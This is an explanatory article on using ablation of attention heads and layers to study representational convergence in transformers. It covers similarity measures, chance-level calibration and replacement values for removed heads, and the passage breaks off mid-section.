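# Removing attention heads and layers to test what causes representational convergence in transformers

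## What representational convergence is and why researchers remove components to study it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. As it processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every word. Researchers can compare the lists for two words, two languages or two models, or compare a model's lists with a recording of someone's brain activity. The lists are often more alike than the inputs themselves appear to be. Representational convergence is similarity beyond a stated baseline, such as the similarity between lists for unrelated inputs. To find out which parts of a network produce it, researchers remove parts from a trained model, which is called ablation, and measure the similarity again.

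### The parts of a transformer

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the starting value of a running sum at that token's position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP. Each block takes the stream as input, computes an output from it and adds that output back in. After the last layer, the stream at a position therefore equals the original token vector plus the output of every block. A final matrix turns that sum into a score for each possible next token.

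Only the attention blocks move information between token positions. Each contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. To compute its output at position *i*, a head multiplies the residual stream at each visible position *j* by a matrix to get a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, with weights that depend on how well the content at *i* matches the content at *j*. When the weight $A_{ij}$ is large, researchers say the head attends from *i* to *j*. An output matrix maps the average back to the size of the residual stream.

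In most software the last step happens for all heads at once: the program joins their results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up:

$$W_O\,[r^{1}; r^{2}; \dots] = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

This identity makes it meaningful to remove a single head. Removal takes one term out of the sum and leaves the other terms in that layer unchanged, although later layers receive a different total, which changes their outputs. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads to choose from, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

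A representation is the vector at one chosen place in this process, such as the residual stream after layer 26 at the last token of a sentence, or the output of one head. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) likens it to a snapshot of one brain region at one moment. The chosen place, called the read-out point, matters because two inputs can have similar representations in the middle layers and quite different ones near the end.

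### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Two kinds of attention head come up often in this research. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, adding information about the preceding token to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

Induction heads work together with previous-token heads. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends back to "sat" and raises its score as the next token. It can find "sat" because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already added to that position the information that the preceding token was "cat". The mechanism therefore needs at least two layers, and Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

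Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that following token's score (copying). Random tokens are a good test because knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Induction heads are ordinary heads that learn this behaviour in training, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) stresses, so researchers have to search for them in every new model. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, later added a second variety, concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or expressions instead of single tokens and matter for tasks such as translating a word.

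### Four claims with the same name

Researchers use the word "convergence" for at least four different findings, and support for one of them is not support for the others.

The most intuitive claim is that a single model represents different inputs similarly when they mean the same thing. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar representations in a model's intermediate layers, and proposes that images and audio share the same space. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports attention heads whose outputs group by concept, whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice.

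Representations of the tokens within a single text can also converge. Attention takes averages, and repeated averaging makes vectors more alike. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes token representations as most distinct at the input and increasingly uniform with depth, an effect known as over-smoothing or rank collapse. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) credits Dong and colleagues (2021) with showing that the collapse proceeds doubly exponentially in a network made only of attention. Residual connections slow it down. Tokens can also converge more selectively, by taking on a structure that exists only in the text. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on an invisible grid and gave a model long random walks from neighbour to neighbour. The model's representations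 of the words took on the grid's layout.

The most famous of the four claims is about separately trained models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. In the analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the same world, so models that learn from either should end up representing it similarly. Individual numbers in one model's representations have no counterpart in another's, so Huh and colleagues test whether inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models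 when compared on Wikipedia images and their captions.

Researchers disagree about how much of this holds up. Phillip Isola, the senior researcher on the original paper, told Quanta Magazine that half the field finds the idea obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wider and deeper models get higher similarity scores even when there is no real similarity. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, but models still agreed about which inputs are near neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether even this agreement is very fine-grained. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours when choosing from 1,024 image–caption pairs, but only 0.8% when choosing from 15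 million items. The modest version of the hypothesis, that models of text and of images agree on broad categories, seems safe, but there is currently no good evidence for the strong version.

The last claim is that models resemble brains. Huh and colleagues mention this briefly as further support for their hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if models are approaching an ideal representation that brains share, larger and more capable models should match brain recordings better. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. When they set to zero a small set of parameters that mattered in all three languages, the correlation between predicted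 and recorded activity fell by 60%.

The same experiment shows why the four claims should be kept separate. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the three languages formed separate clusters before the removal but largely overlapped afterwards, and a standard measure of cluster separation dropped from 0.43 to 0.06. The removal made the model less like a brain but made its languages more like each other, so whether it "reduced convergence" depends on what is being compared.

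### From a similarity score to a causal claim

A similarity score depends only on the two sets of vectors it compares, and very different computations can produce the same vectors. Park and colleagues, for example, interpret the word grid as something the model builds to predict the next word. A later analysis, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, instead attributes the grid to previous-token heads, which mix each word with the word before it. On a random walk, the previous word is always a grid neighbour, so the grid appears as a byproduct of this mixing. Both accounts predict the same grid, so examining it more closely will not show which is right.

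Correlations between components and representations can also be misleading. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues gave models sequences that follow an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, and asked for the next element. In Llama-3.1-70B, the more a head's attention favoured repeated symbols, the more its output tended to reflect the abstract pattern (a correlation of 0.45), and the heads that scored highest on each measure were at similar depths. Yet the pattern representation in later heads did not appear to depend on the heads that favoured repeated symbols, because it was still intact after the team removed 130 of them.

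Head removal goes back to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019), which switched off heads one at a time in a trained translation model. Removing a single head significantly changed translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention layers, and removing four of those improved it. Removing about 20% of all heads from that model, or 40% from the language model BERT, did not noticeably hurt performance.

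Applied to convergence, the reasoning runs as follows. Let *S* be a similarity score on fixed inputs at a fixed read-out point, and let *C* be a head, a layer or a set of them. If *C* produces *S*, then removing *C* should reduce *S* more than removing comparable components does. In symbols, with *M* for the intact model and *C′* for a comparable set of components:

$$S(M) - S(M \text{ without } C) \;>\; S(M) - S(M \text{ without } C')$$

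The comparison on the right is easy to neglect, but a result can mean little without it. Pinier and colleagues also removed 800 heads that attend mainly to the odd symbol out, like the B in AAABAAA. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5%, but removing 800 random heads typically pushed it below 50%, so the model relied less on these heads than on a typical random set. Without the comparison, the drop would have looked like evidence that these heads contribute to the task.

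Deciding what counts as "comparable" is harder. When Cui and colleagues zeroed their shared parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text, where lower is better) rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that damaged can hardly predict language, so it would be surprising if it still predicted brain activity well. They also compared their lesions with random ones, but this can rule out general damage as the explanation only if the random lesions hurt the model about as much.

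*S* must also measure the similarity itself, not the model's performance, which Michel and colleagues and much later work measured. The two are often only weakly related. Opiełka and colleagues found that the heads that represent a concept alike across formats are largely not the heads that drive the model's answers. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent time horizons, reports only weak correlations between how well a head encodes the property and how much it affects the output, at every model size tested. Something similar seems to hold between models. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), deleting an entire subspace of the models' internal state changed only 5.5% of answers on problems that most models solve, and the paper concludes that most of the similarity between models plays no part in producing answers. Accuracy after ablation, whether it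 drops or stays stable, is therefore no sign of whether the shared representation remains.

### Necessity, sufficiency and training

Removing *C* tests whether it is necessary for the similarity in this model and on these inputs. It does not test whether *C* is sufficient, meaning that it could produce the similarity without the help of other components. If heads A and B do the same job, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so removing one changes nothing while removing both destroys the similarity. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) lists this redundancy among the main difficulties of the method, together with the tendency of later components to compensate for a missing one. Because of both, finding no change after a removal is weaker evidence than finding a clear drop in similarity.

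Even a clear drop does not show that the removed component produces the effect directly. The component may be necessary only because it feeds the ones that do, as a previous-token head feeds an induction head. Showing that a mechanism is sufficient usually requires creating the effect rather than removing it. The induction-circuits analysis did this for the word grid by starting with 16 random vectors, one per word, and adding to each the average of its grid neighbours. Doing this once was enough to make the grid appear, so neighbour mixing can create the pattern. The toy model does not establish that real heads do the same thing, because they pass the previous token through a matrix that discards much of the information.

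The components that carry the similarity in a finished model may also differ from what caused it to arise in training. Olsson and colleagues were careful about this distinction when they studied in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions as it sees more text. They observed that induction heads form at the same time as the ability improves, changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, and knocked the heads out of small trained models. Only the knock-outs are ablations in the usual sense, and they don't show what training would have produced if the heads had never formed.

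In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained a model without rewarding it for predicting tokens that an induction head could have copied. It ended up 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences, but it learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt about as early in training as the ordinary model did.

That experiment was about abilities, but the distinction matters at least as much for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues explain convergence entirely through pressures during training. They argue that as models train on more tasks, fewer representations can serve all of them, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. Removing heads from a finished model can reveal which components its agreement with other models depends on, but testing whether those pressures created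 the agreement requires changing the training.

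## How to measure convergence and say what losing it would mean

Whether removing a component reduces similarity depends partly on the similarity measure, and changing the measure can reverse the result. Most work uses either cosine similarity, which compares two vectors, or one of CKA, RSA and mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which compare two sets of vectors for the same inputs.

### Four measures and a small case

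The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and ignores vector length. It suits claims about one model, such as whether a sentence and its translation have similar vectors. It cannot compare separately trained models, because their coordinates do not correspond.

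The other three measures get around this by comparing relations between inputs. Put the representations of *n* inputs in the rows of a matrix *X* for one model, and those of the same inputs in the rows of *Y* for the other. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts the mean of each column, which gives $X_c$ and $Y_c$, and then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X_c^\top Y_c\|_F^2}{\|X_c^\top X_c\|_F\,\|Y_c^\top Y_c\|_F}$$

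where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is high when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in *X* also have a large one in *Y*. Rotating either set or rescaling it as a whole makes no difference, but stretching it in one direction does.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs for each set, for instance one minus the cosine, and computes the rank correlation of the two tables:

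$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_{\text{Spearman}}(D_X,D_Y)$$

Only the order of the dissimilarities counts, not their size. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap depends on even less. With $N_X(i)$ for the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in *X*, it is

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

This ignores how far away the neighbours are, and how everything beyond them is arranged.

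The measures can be calculated by hand for four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each represented by a single number. In *X* their values are 0, 1, 3 and 7. In *Y*, *b* has moved to 2. With single numbers, CKA is the squared correlation. After centring, the products sum to 27 and the squares sum to 28.75 for *X* and 26 for *Y*, so CKA is 27² / (28.75 × 26) = 0.975. For RSA, the six distances in *X*, from smallest to largest, are *ab*, *bc*, *ac*, *cd*, *bd* and *ad*. Moving *b* swaps the first two, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35) = 0.943. With *k* = 1, the nearest neighbour of *b* changes from *a* to *c* while the other three inputs keep theirs, so the overlap is 0.75. The second row of the table shows the same calculation with *b* back at 1 and *d* moved far away.

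| Change from *X* | CKA | RSA | Neighbour overlap (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* moves from 1 to 2 | 0.975 | 0.943 | 0.75 |
| *d* moves from 7 to 30 | 0.896 | 1 | 1 |

An ablation with the first effect would barely lower CKA but substantially lower neighbour overlap, while one with the second effect would lower only CKA.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank measures of convergence by strictness. If two sets of representations have the same distances between points, they also have the same order of distances and therefore the same neighbours, but sets with the same neighbours can still space them quite differently. It is therefore worth reporting one measure of overall geometry and one of neighbours, and saying whether a claim about convergence concerns geometry or neighbours.

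### The matched-pair contrast

A raw similarity score includes everything two inputs have in common. An English sentence and its French translation may have similar vectors because they mean the same thing, but also because they are equally long, are about the same topic, or go through a model that represents all sentences much alike. The matched-pair contrast subtracts what comparable pairs share anyway:

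$$\Delta=\operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j)\in P}s(i,j)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{(i,j)\in Q}s(i,j)$$

Here *s* is the similarity of two inputs, *P* is the set of pairs that should converge, and *Q* is a set of comparable pairs that should not. For translations, *Q* would match each English sentence with a French one of similar length and topic but different meaning. If a removal lowers the average similarity of both sets by the same amount, Δ stays the same, and the model has lost similarity in general but not the extra similarity between inputs that share a meaning.

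Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, test similarity measures in much the same way. They trained groups of models so that members of a group should be more alike than members of different groups, and counted how often each measure scored them that way. For pairs of inputs, the equivalent is the share of comparisons in which a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one. This share is useful alongside Δ, which can shrink merely because a removal moves all similarities closer together.

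### Very large activations

Removing a component can eliminate an almost perfect cosine similarity without removing anything specific to either input. For example, two inputs might have the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1), where one component writes the constant 100 into the first coordinate for every input. Their cosine similarity is 9,999 / 10,001, or about 0.9998. Without that component, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine similarity is −1.

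The contrast alone does not solve the problem. If a matching pair has identical vectors, its cosine is 1 before and after the constant is removed. Its contrast with the pair above, however, rises from 0.0002 to 2, so the removal appears to make convergence ten thousand times stronger.

Subtracting the mean does solve the problem. Suppose the mean over a large set of inputs is (100, 0). Centring turns (100, 1) and (100, −1) into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. After the removal, the mean is (0, 0) and the cosine is again −1. The mean has to come from many inputs, because subtracting the average of only two vectors always leaves them pointing in opposite directions. It also has to be recomputed after the removal, because subtracting the old mean from the new vectors gives (−100, 1) and (−100, −1), and the cosine returns to 0.9998.

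Real language models have coordinates like this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the average cosine between random tokens into the contributions of individual dimensions. In one layer of XLNet, a 2019 model, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single dimension supplied more than 99% of it. In the model's final layer, the largest dimension averaged 180, while the rest averaged about −0.08. The researchers also tested the effect of setting dimensions to zero, and found that the ones that dominated the cosine did not dominate the models' predictions.

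Those models are old, but Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, describe a few exceptionally large channels as pervasive in large language models. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports these massive activations in the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Pythia families, with magnitudes that grow with model size. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the token that carries them has highly consistent properties across inputs and layers, so the activations act much like the constant 100. Mao and colleagues trace them to a single feed-forward block, whose output becomes massive when one input channel passes a certain value. Removing that block could therefore change the raw cosine of any two vectors that contain these activations.

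Even after centring, a dimension can vary so much that it determines which pairs look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the cosines computed without it explained less than 5% of the variance in the original cosines. Standardising each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, corrected for this. RSA and neighbour overlap need the same precautions when they use cosine distance. Only CKA has centring built in.

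Researchers should choose the preprocessing before they see the results, because the choice can change them. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that centring and normalising consistently raised the alignment between models. Shi and colleagues compared BLOOMZ language models of different sizes with vision models. The correlation between model size and CKA was 0.70 with the preprocessing from the original Platonic study, which clips extreme values before normalising, and −1.00 with normalisation alone.

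### Chance levels and the weaknesses of CKA

Two unrelated sets of vectors do not have a CKA of zero. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. For *n* inputs and *P* dimensions in each set, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{P}{P+n+1}$$

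With 4,096 dimensions, which is common in mid-sized language models, random data would have an ordinary CKA score of about 0.98 on 100 inputs, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.29 on 10,000. The problem is worst for brain recordings, where inputs are few. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with magnetoencephalography recordings, ordinary CKA was equally high whether or not they had shuffled the brain responses.

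Real representations vary along fewer directions than they have dimensions, so their chance level is usually lower. Shi and colleagues give its exact average over all shuffles:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{PR_X\,PR_Y}}{n-1},\qquad PR_X=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\bar K_X)^2}{\|\bar K_X\|_F^2}$$

where $\bar K_X=X_cX_c^\top$ and *PR*, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions that carry the variation. This matters for ablation even though the number of dimensions stays fixed. Removing a component that wrote one dominant direction leaves the remaining variation more evenly spread, which raises the participation ratio and the chance level with it. CKA can then go up although the inputs correspond no better than before, so the chance level has to be measured again after every removal.

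A debiased version of CKA avoids most of this. It leaves out each input's similarity to itself, which is where the inflation comes from. Let *K* and *L* be the tables of inner products $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ with zeros on the diagonal, and **1** a column of ones. The debiased score is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$, with

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(KL)+\frac{\mathbf 1^\top K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^\top L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top KL\,\mathbf 1\right]$$

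Its average over shuffles is zero. By Shi and colleagues' formula, its typical deviation from zero with 1,000 inputs is only about 0.0014.

Debiasing does not help with outliers, such as input *d* in the small case. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) explains why CKA is sensitive to them and shows that CKA values can be changed considerably without substantially changing what the models do. A simple precaution is to repeat the analysis without the most extreme inputs.

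The opposite failure, in which the score stays the same although the network works differently, is harder to guard against. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained image networks to recognise digits and pushed the neurons in some of them to specialise in one digit each. CKA between specialised and ordinary networks was 0.976, the same as between ordinary networks, and RSA did not differ significantly. Yet the specialised networks had measurably different internal pathways and performed worse on blurred images. An unchanged score after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network still produces its representations in the same way.

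CKA is still useful despite these weaknesses. In Klabunde and colleagues' tests of 24 measures, it ranked first for language models but only eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks. Debiased CKA is a sensible default for language models as long as it is used with a neighbour measure.

For any measure, researchers can estimate the chance level by shuffling, as Gröger and colleagues do. They keep *X* fixed, randomly reorder the rows of *Y* so that each input is paired with a wrong one, and recompute the score, usually 200 times. The threshold τ is the value that only about 5% of the scores exceed, and the calibrated score is

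$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

so that 0 means no better than chance and a perfect match remains 1. The shuffles have to respect the structure of the data. If the inputs come in groups, such as several sentences on each topic, shuffling freely across topics also breaks up similarity that comes from the topic alone. Shuffling within topics preserves it, which makes the result comparable to a matched-pair contrast.

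### One hypothesis under several measures

The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis shows how much conclusions can depend on these choices. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, found "only a very weak trend of alignment between models", and switched to neighbour overlap. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison, raw CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration cut that correlation to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

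That result is weaker evidence against global convergence than it first appears. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues had, and then calibrated this maximum. Shi and colleagues show that the threshold for a maximum follows the layers with the highest chance level, and that in some model families this level grows at least as fast as the score. Calibration changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 among the LLaMA-1 models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 among the Pythia models. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

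Neighbour overlap depends on the size of the collection. With only 1,024 image–caption pairs, two models may agree on a neighbour simply because nothing closer is available. With a million, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The drop that Koepke and colleagues found on 15 million items was even steeper for the single nearest neighbour, from 5.8% to 0.1%. With a million items and *k* = 10, stronger language models also no longer tended to agree more with vision models. The tendency returned when the researchers let *k* grow to 1% of the collection.

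Shi and colleagues object that this is at least partly a change of scale, because ten neighbours are 1% of a thousand items but 0.001% of a million, which makes the larger test much finer. They are right, but scale does not explain everything, since pairs of models of the same modality kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Shi and colleagues found a similar difference when they enlarged a set of images from 256 to 16,384 with *k* = 10. Overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while overlap between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed barely changed.

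An ablation study can avoid this by keeping the inputs fixed and reporting two values of *k*, because a removal might destroy fine distinctions but leave broad categories intact. CKA could miss that loss. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% as high as agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as high when measured by RSA. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA, so removing a head that writes mainly to other directions could barely change the score.

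### Choosing the read-out point

Convergence has to be measured after the removed component, because the removal can't change anything earlier in the network. A drop measured directly after the component reflects the component's own contribution, while a drop measured several layers later also reflects how the layers in between responded.

Token position also matters. The last token of a sentence can carry information from all the tokens before it, so it is a natural choice for comparing whole sentences. For language models, Huh and colleagues instead averaged over all tokens. An average includes any token with massive activations, so centring or standardising is particularly important when averaging.

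Comparisons between models often use the score of the best-matching pair of layers, but this is risky in ablation. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average. The highest score may also barely change if a removal destroys similarity at layer 16 but leaves it intact at layer 10. It is better to choose the layer on the intact model with a separate set of inputs, keep it for every removal, and also show the scores for all layers. If the claim is about a maximum, each shuffle has to apply the same reordering to every layer and take the maximum again.

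### Fixing the floor and the size of a loss in advance

A drop is hard to interpret without a floor, the score that would remain if there were no convergence. Shuffled pairs provide one by removing the correspondence between inputs. An untrained network with the same architecture provides another, by showing how much similarity comes from the architecture and from surface features of the inputs, such as shared words. The second is a less dependable floor, since untrained networks sometimes score higher than trained ones. With a floor *F*, measured separately before and after the removal, the share of the similarity that remains is

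$$R=\frac{S_{\text{ablated}}-F_{\text{ablated}}}{S_{\text{intact}}-F_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose removing heads or layers lowered the neighbour overlap on 1,024 items from 0.135 to 0.07. The chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), here 0.0098, so *R* would be 0.060 / 0.125, or 48%.

Noise in the inputs also limits measured convergence. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, points out that a caption conveys only part of a scene, and that models differ in how much their representations depend on its wording. Measured CKA is then the CKA of the underlying scene representations multiplied by a reliability factor of at most 1 for each model. In one of Kutlu's two datasets, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters beat every 7-billion-parameter language model on single captions, but fell behind the Pythia models after correction for reliability. An ablation could therefore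 lower measured CKA by making a model more sensitive to wording, without damaging its representation of meaning. Averaging over several paraphrases of each input helps distinguish sensitivity to wording from damage to meaning.

There is no standard cut-off for partial or complete loss, so researchers have to set their own before the experiment. One workable rule uses a 95% confidence interval for *R*. The loss is complete if the whole interval is below 0.1, partial if it is between 0.1 and 0.8, and negligible if it is above 0.8. Anything else is undecided. A score that is not significantly above the floor is not enough to establish complete loss, because with few inputs the interval may stretch from 0 to 0.5. Simple resampling can also distort the interval because it draws some inputs twice, and the copies are each other's nearest neighbours in both sets. Kutlu used a weighted version to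 avoid this bias.

Shi and colleagues made such a commitment. In their training experiments, they called agreement between runs reliable only if the lower confidence bound on the share of agreeing pairs was above 0.9, and unreliable only if the upper bound was below 0.8. They also recorded a prediction that calibration would lower the CKA trend among the Pythia models by at least 0.10. The trend fell by only 0.04, so they reported the prediction as unconfirmed. An ablation study should record the direction of the expected change as well as its size, because damaging a model can raise similarity as well as lower it.

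## How to remove a head: where to cut and what to put in its place

To remove a head, researchers run the trained model as usual but overwrite that head's output with another value. The point in the computation where they overwrite it and the value they substitute determine what the experiment tests.

### Cutting before the output projection

The removal is one extra step in the middle of an attention block's computation:

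1. Each head computes its weighted average $r^h$ at every token position.
2. The program joins the averages of all heads end to end, so that each head occupies its own slice of one long vector.
3. The researcher overwrites the slice of the head to be removed.
4. The output projection multiplies the long vector, which mixes all the slices.
5. The block adds the result to the residual stream, and the later layers run as usual.

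After step 4, no part of the vector belongs to a single head. Take a layer with two heads that each produce one number, 3 for head 1 and 1 for head 2. If the rows of the projection are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the layer writes

$$3\,(1,1)+1\,(1,-1)=(4,2)$$

Setting head 1's number to zero before the projection leaves (1, −1), which is head 2's contribution. If the researcher instead zeroes the first output channel after the projection, assuming that it belongs to head 1, the layer writes (0, 2). The remaining 2 is 3 from head 1 minus 1 from head 2, so both heads still contribute to the output.

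The correct place to intercept is the input of the output projection. Intercepting the output of the whole attention block is an easy mistake to make because it looks like the natural approach. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured how badly it distorts results.

A common check is to overwrite a component with its own output, which should change nothing. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of a text encoder, reports a difference of exactly zero from doing this with whole layers. However, a cut in the wrong place would also pass this check. A better test is whether the change in the block's output equals the change in the head's slice multiplied by that head's rows of the projection.

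Another reason to cut before the output projection is that a replacement inserted after it could point in directions the head can never write to, as Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. A head in GPT-2 small, for example, produces 64 numbers, so it can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream.

Overwriting every slice removes all of a layer's attention, whereas skipping the whole layer also removes its feed-forward block.

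### Four replacement values

A head's output on an input *x* can be split into two parts:

$$r(x)=\mu+\delta(x)$$

Here μ is the head's average output over a set of reference inputs, and δ(*x*) is the part specific to *x*. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to distinguish the two simplest methods. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(*x*). Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another input *x′*. Optimal ablation inserts a constant *a*\*, found by training, that harms the model's predictions as little as possible. The last column of the table gives the average harm that Li and Janson measured in the GPT-2 small experiment described below.

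| Method | New value | What it removes | Did the network meet this value in training? | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | μ and δ(*x*) | Almost never | 0.0584 |
| Mean | μ | δ(*x*) | Not necessarily | 0.0405 |
| Resample | μ + δ(*x′*) | The link between the output and *x* | Yes, but not together with the rest of *x* | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | *a*\* | δ(*x*), and μ unless *a*\* equals it | Not necessarily | 0.0035 |

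Zero ablation is the simplest method because it needs no reference data. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so its output is exactly zero only if those vectors are zero or cancel out. Some models, including GPT-2, also add a fixed bias to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias passes through the average unchanged, and zero ablation removes it too.

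Zero is often close to a head's usual output. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) looked at the individual numbers that heads produce before the projection. Most were distributed around zero, but a minority were not, and some had two peaks with neither at zero. Two peaks are a problem for mean ablation too, because the mean can be a value the number never takes. For example, a number that is always either −1 or 1 has a mean of 0.

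Pochinkov and colleagues also compared the methods by overwriting a random half of these numbers. In Mistral 7B, an open language model, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zeros, to 50% with means and to 51% with each number's most common value. Resampling lowered it much further, to 18–27%, depending on which text supplied the values. But in RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, zeros did slightly better than means once the researchers had overwritten 90% of the numbers.

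Resampling inserts only values that the head really produces, but it does so much damage because it can combine them in unnatural ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which natural vectors never exceed a certain length. If the limit is 1, then (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both natural. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which has a length of 1.27 and so exceeds the limit. Unnatural states are not always harmful, because the difference may not affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting the harmful ones on cases where the correct answer is known.

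### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's output can harm predictions in two ways: deletion, where the model loses information about the input, and spoofing, where the replacement gives the model false or contradictory information. Suppose a model relies on one component to distinguish two inputs. If it loses the component's information and handles the gap sensibly, it will give each answer a probability of 50%, but if it receives the component's value for the other input, it will give the wrong answer a probability of 100%. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the component contributed.

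Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all insert a value that does not depend on the input, so they all delete the same information. If one of them does more harm than another, the excess must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least harm:

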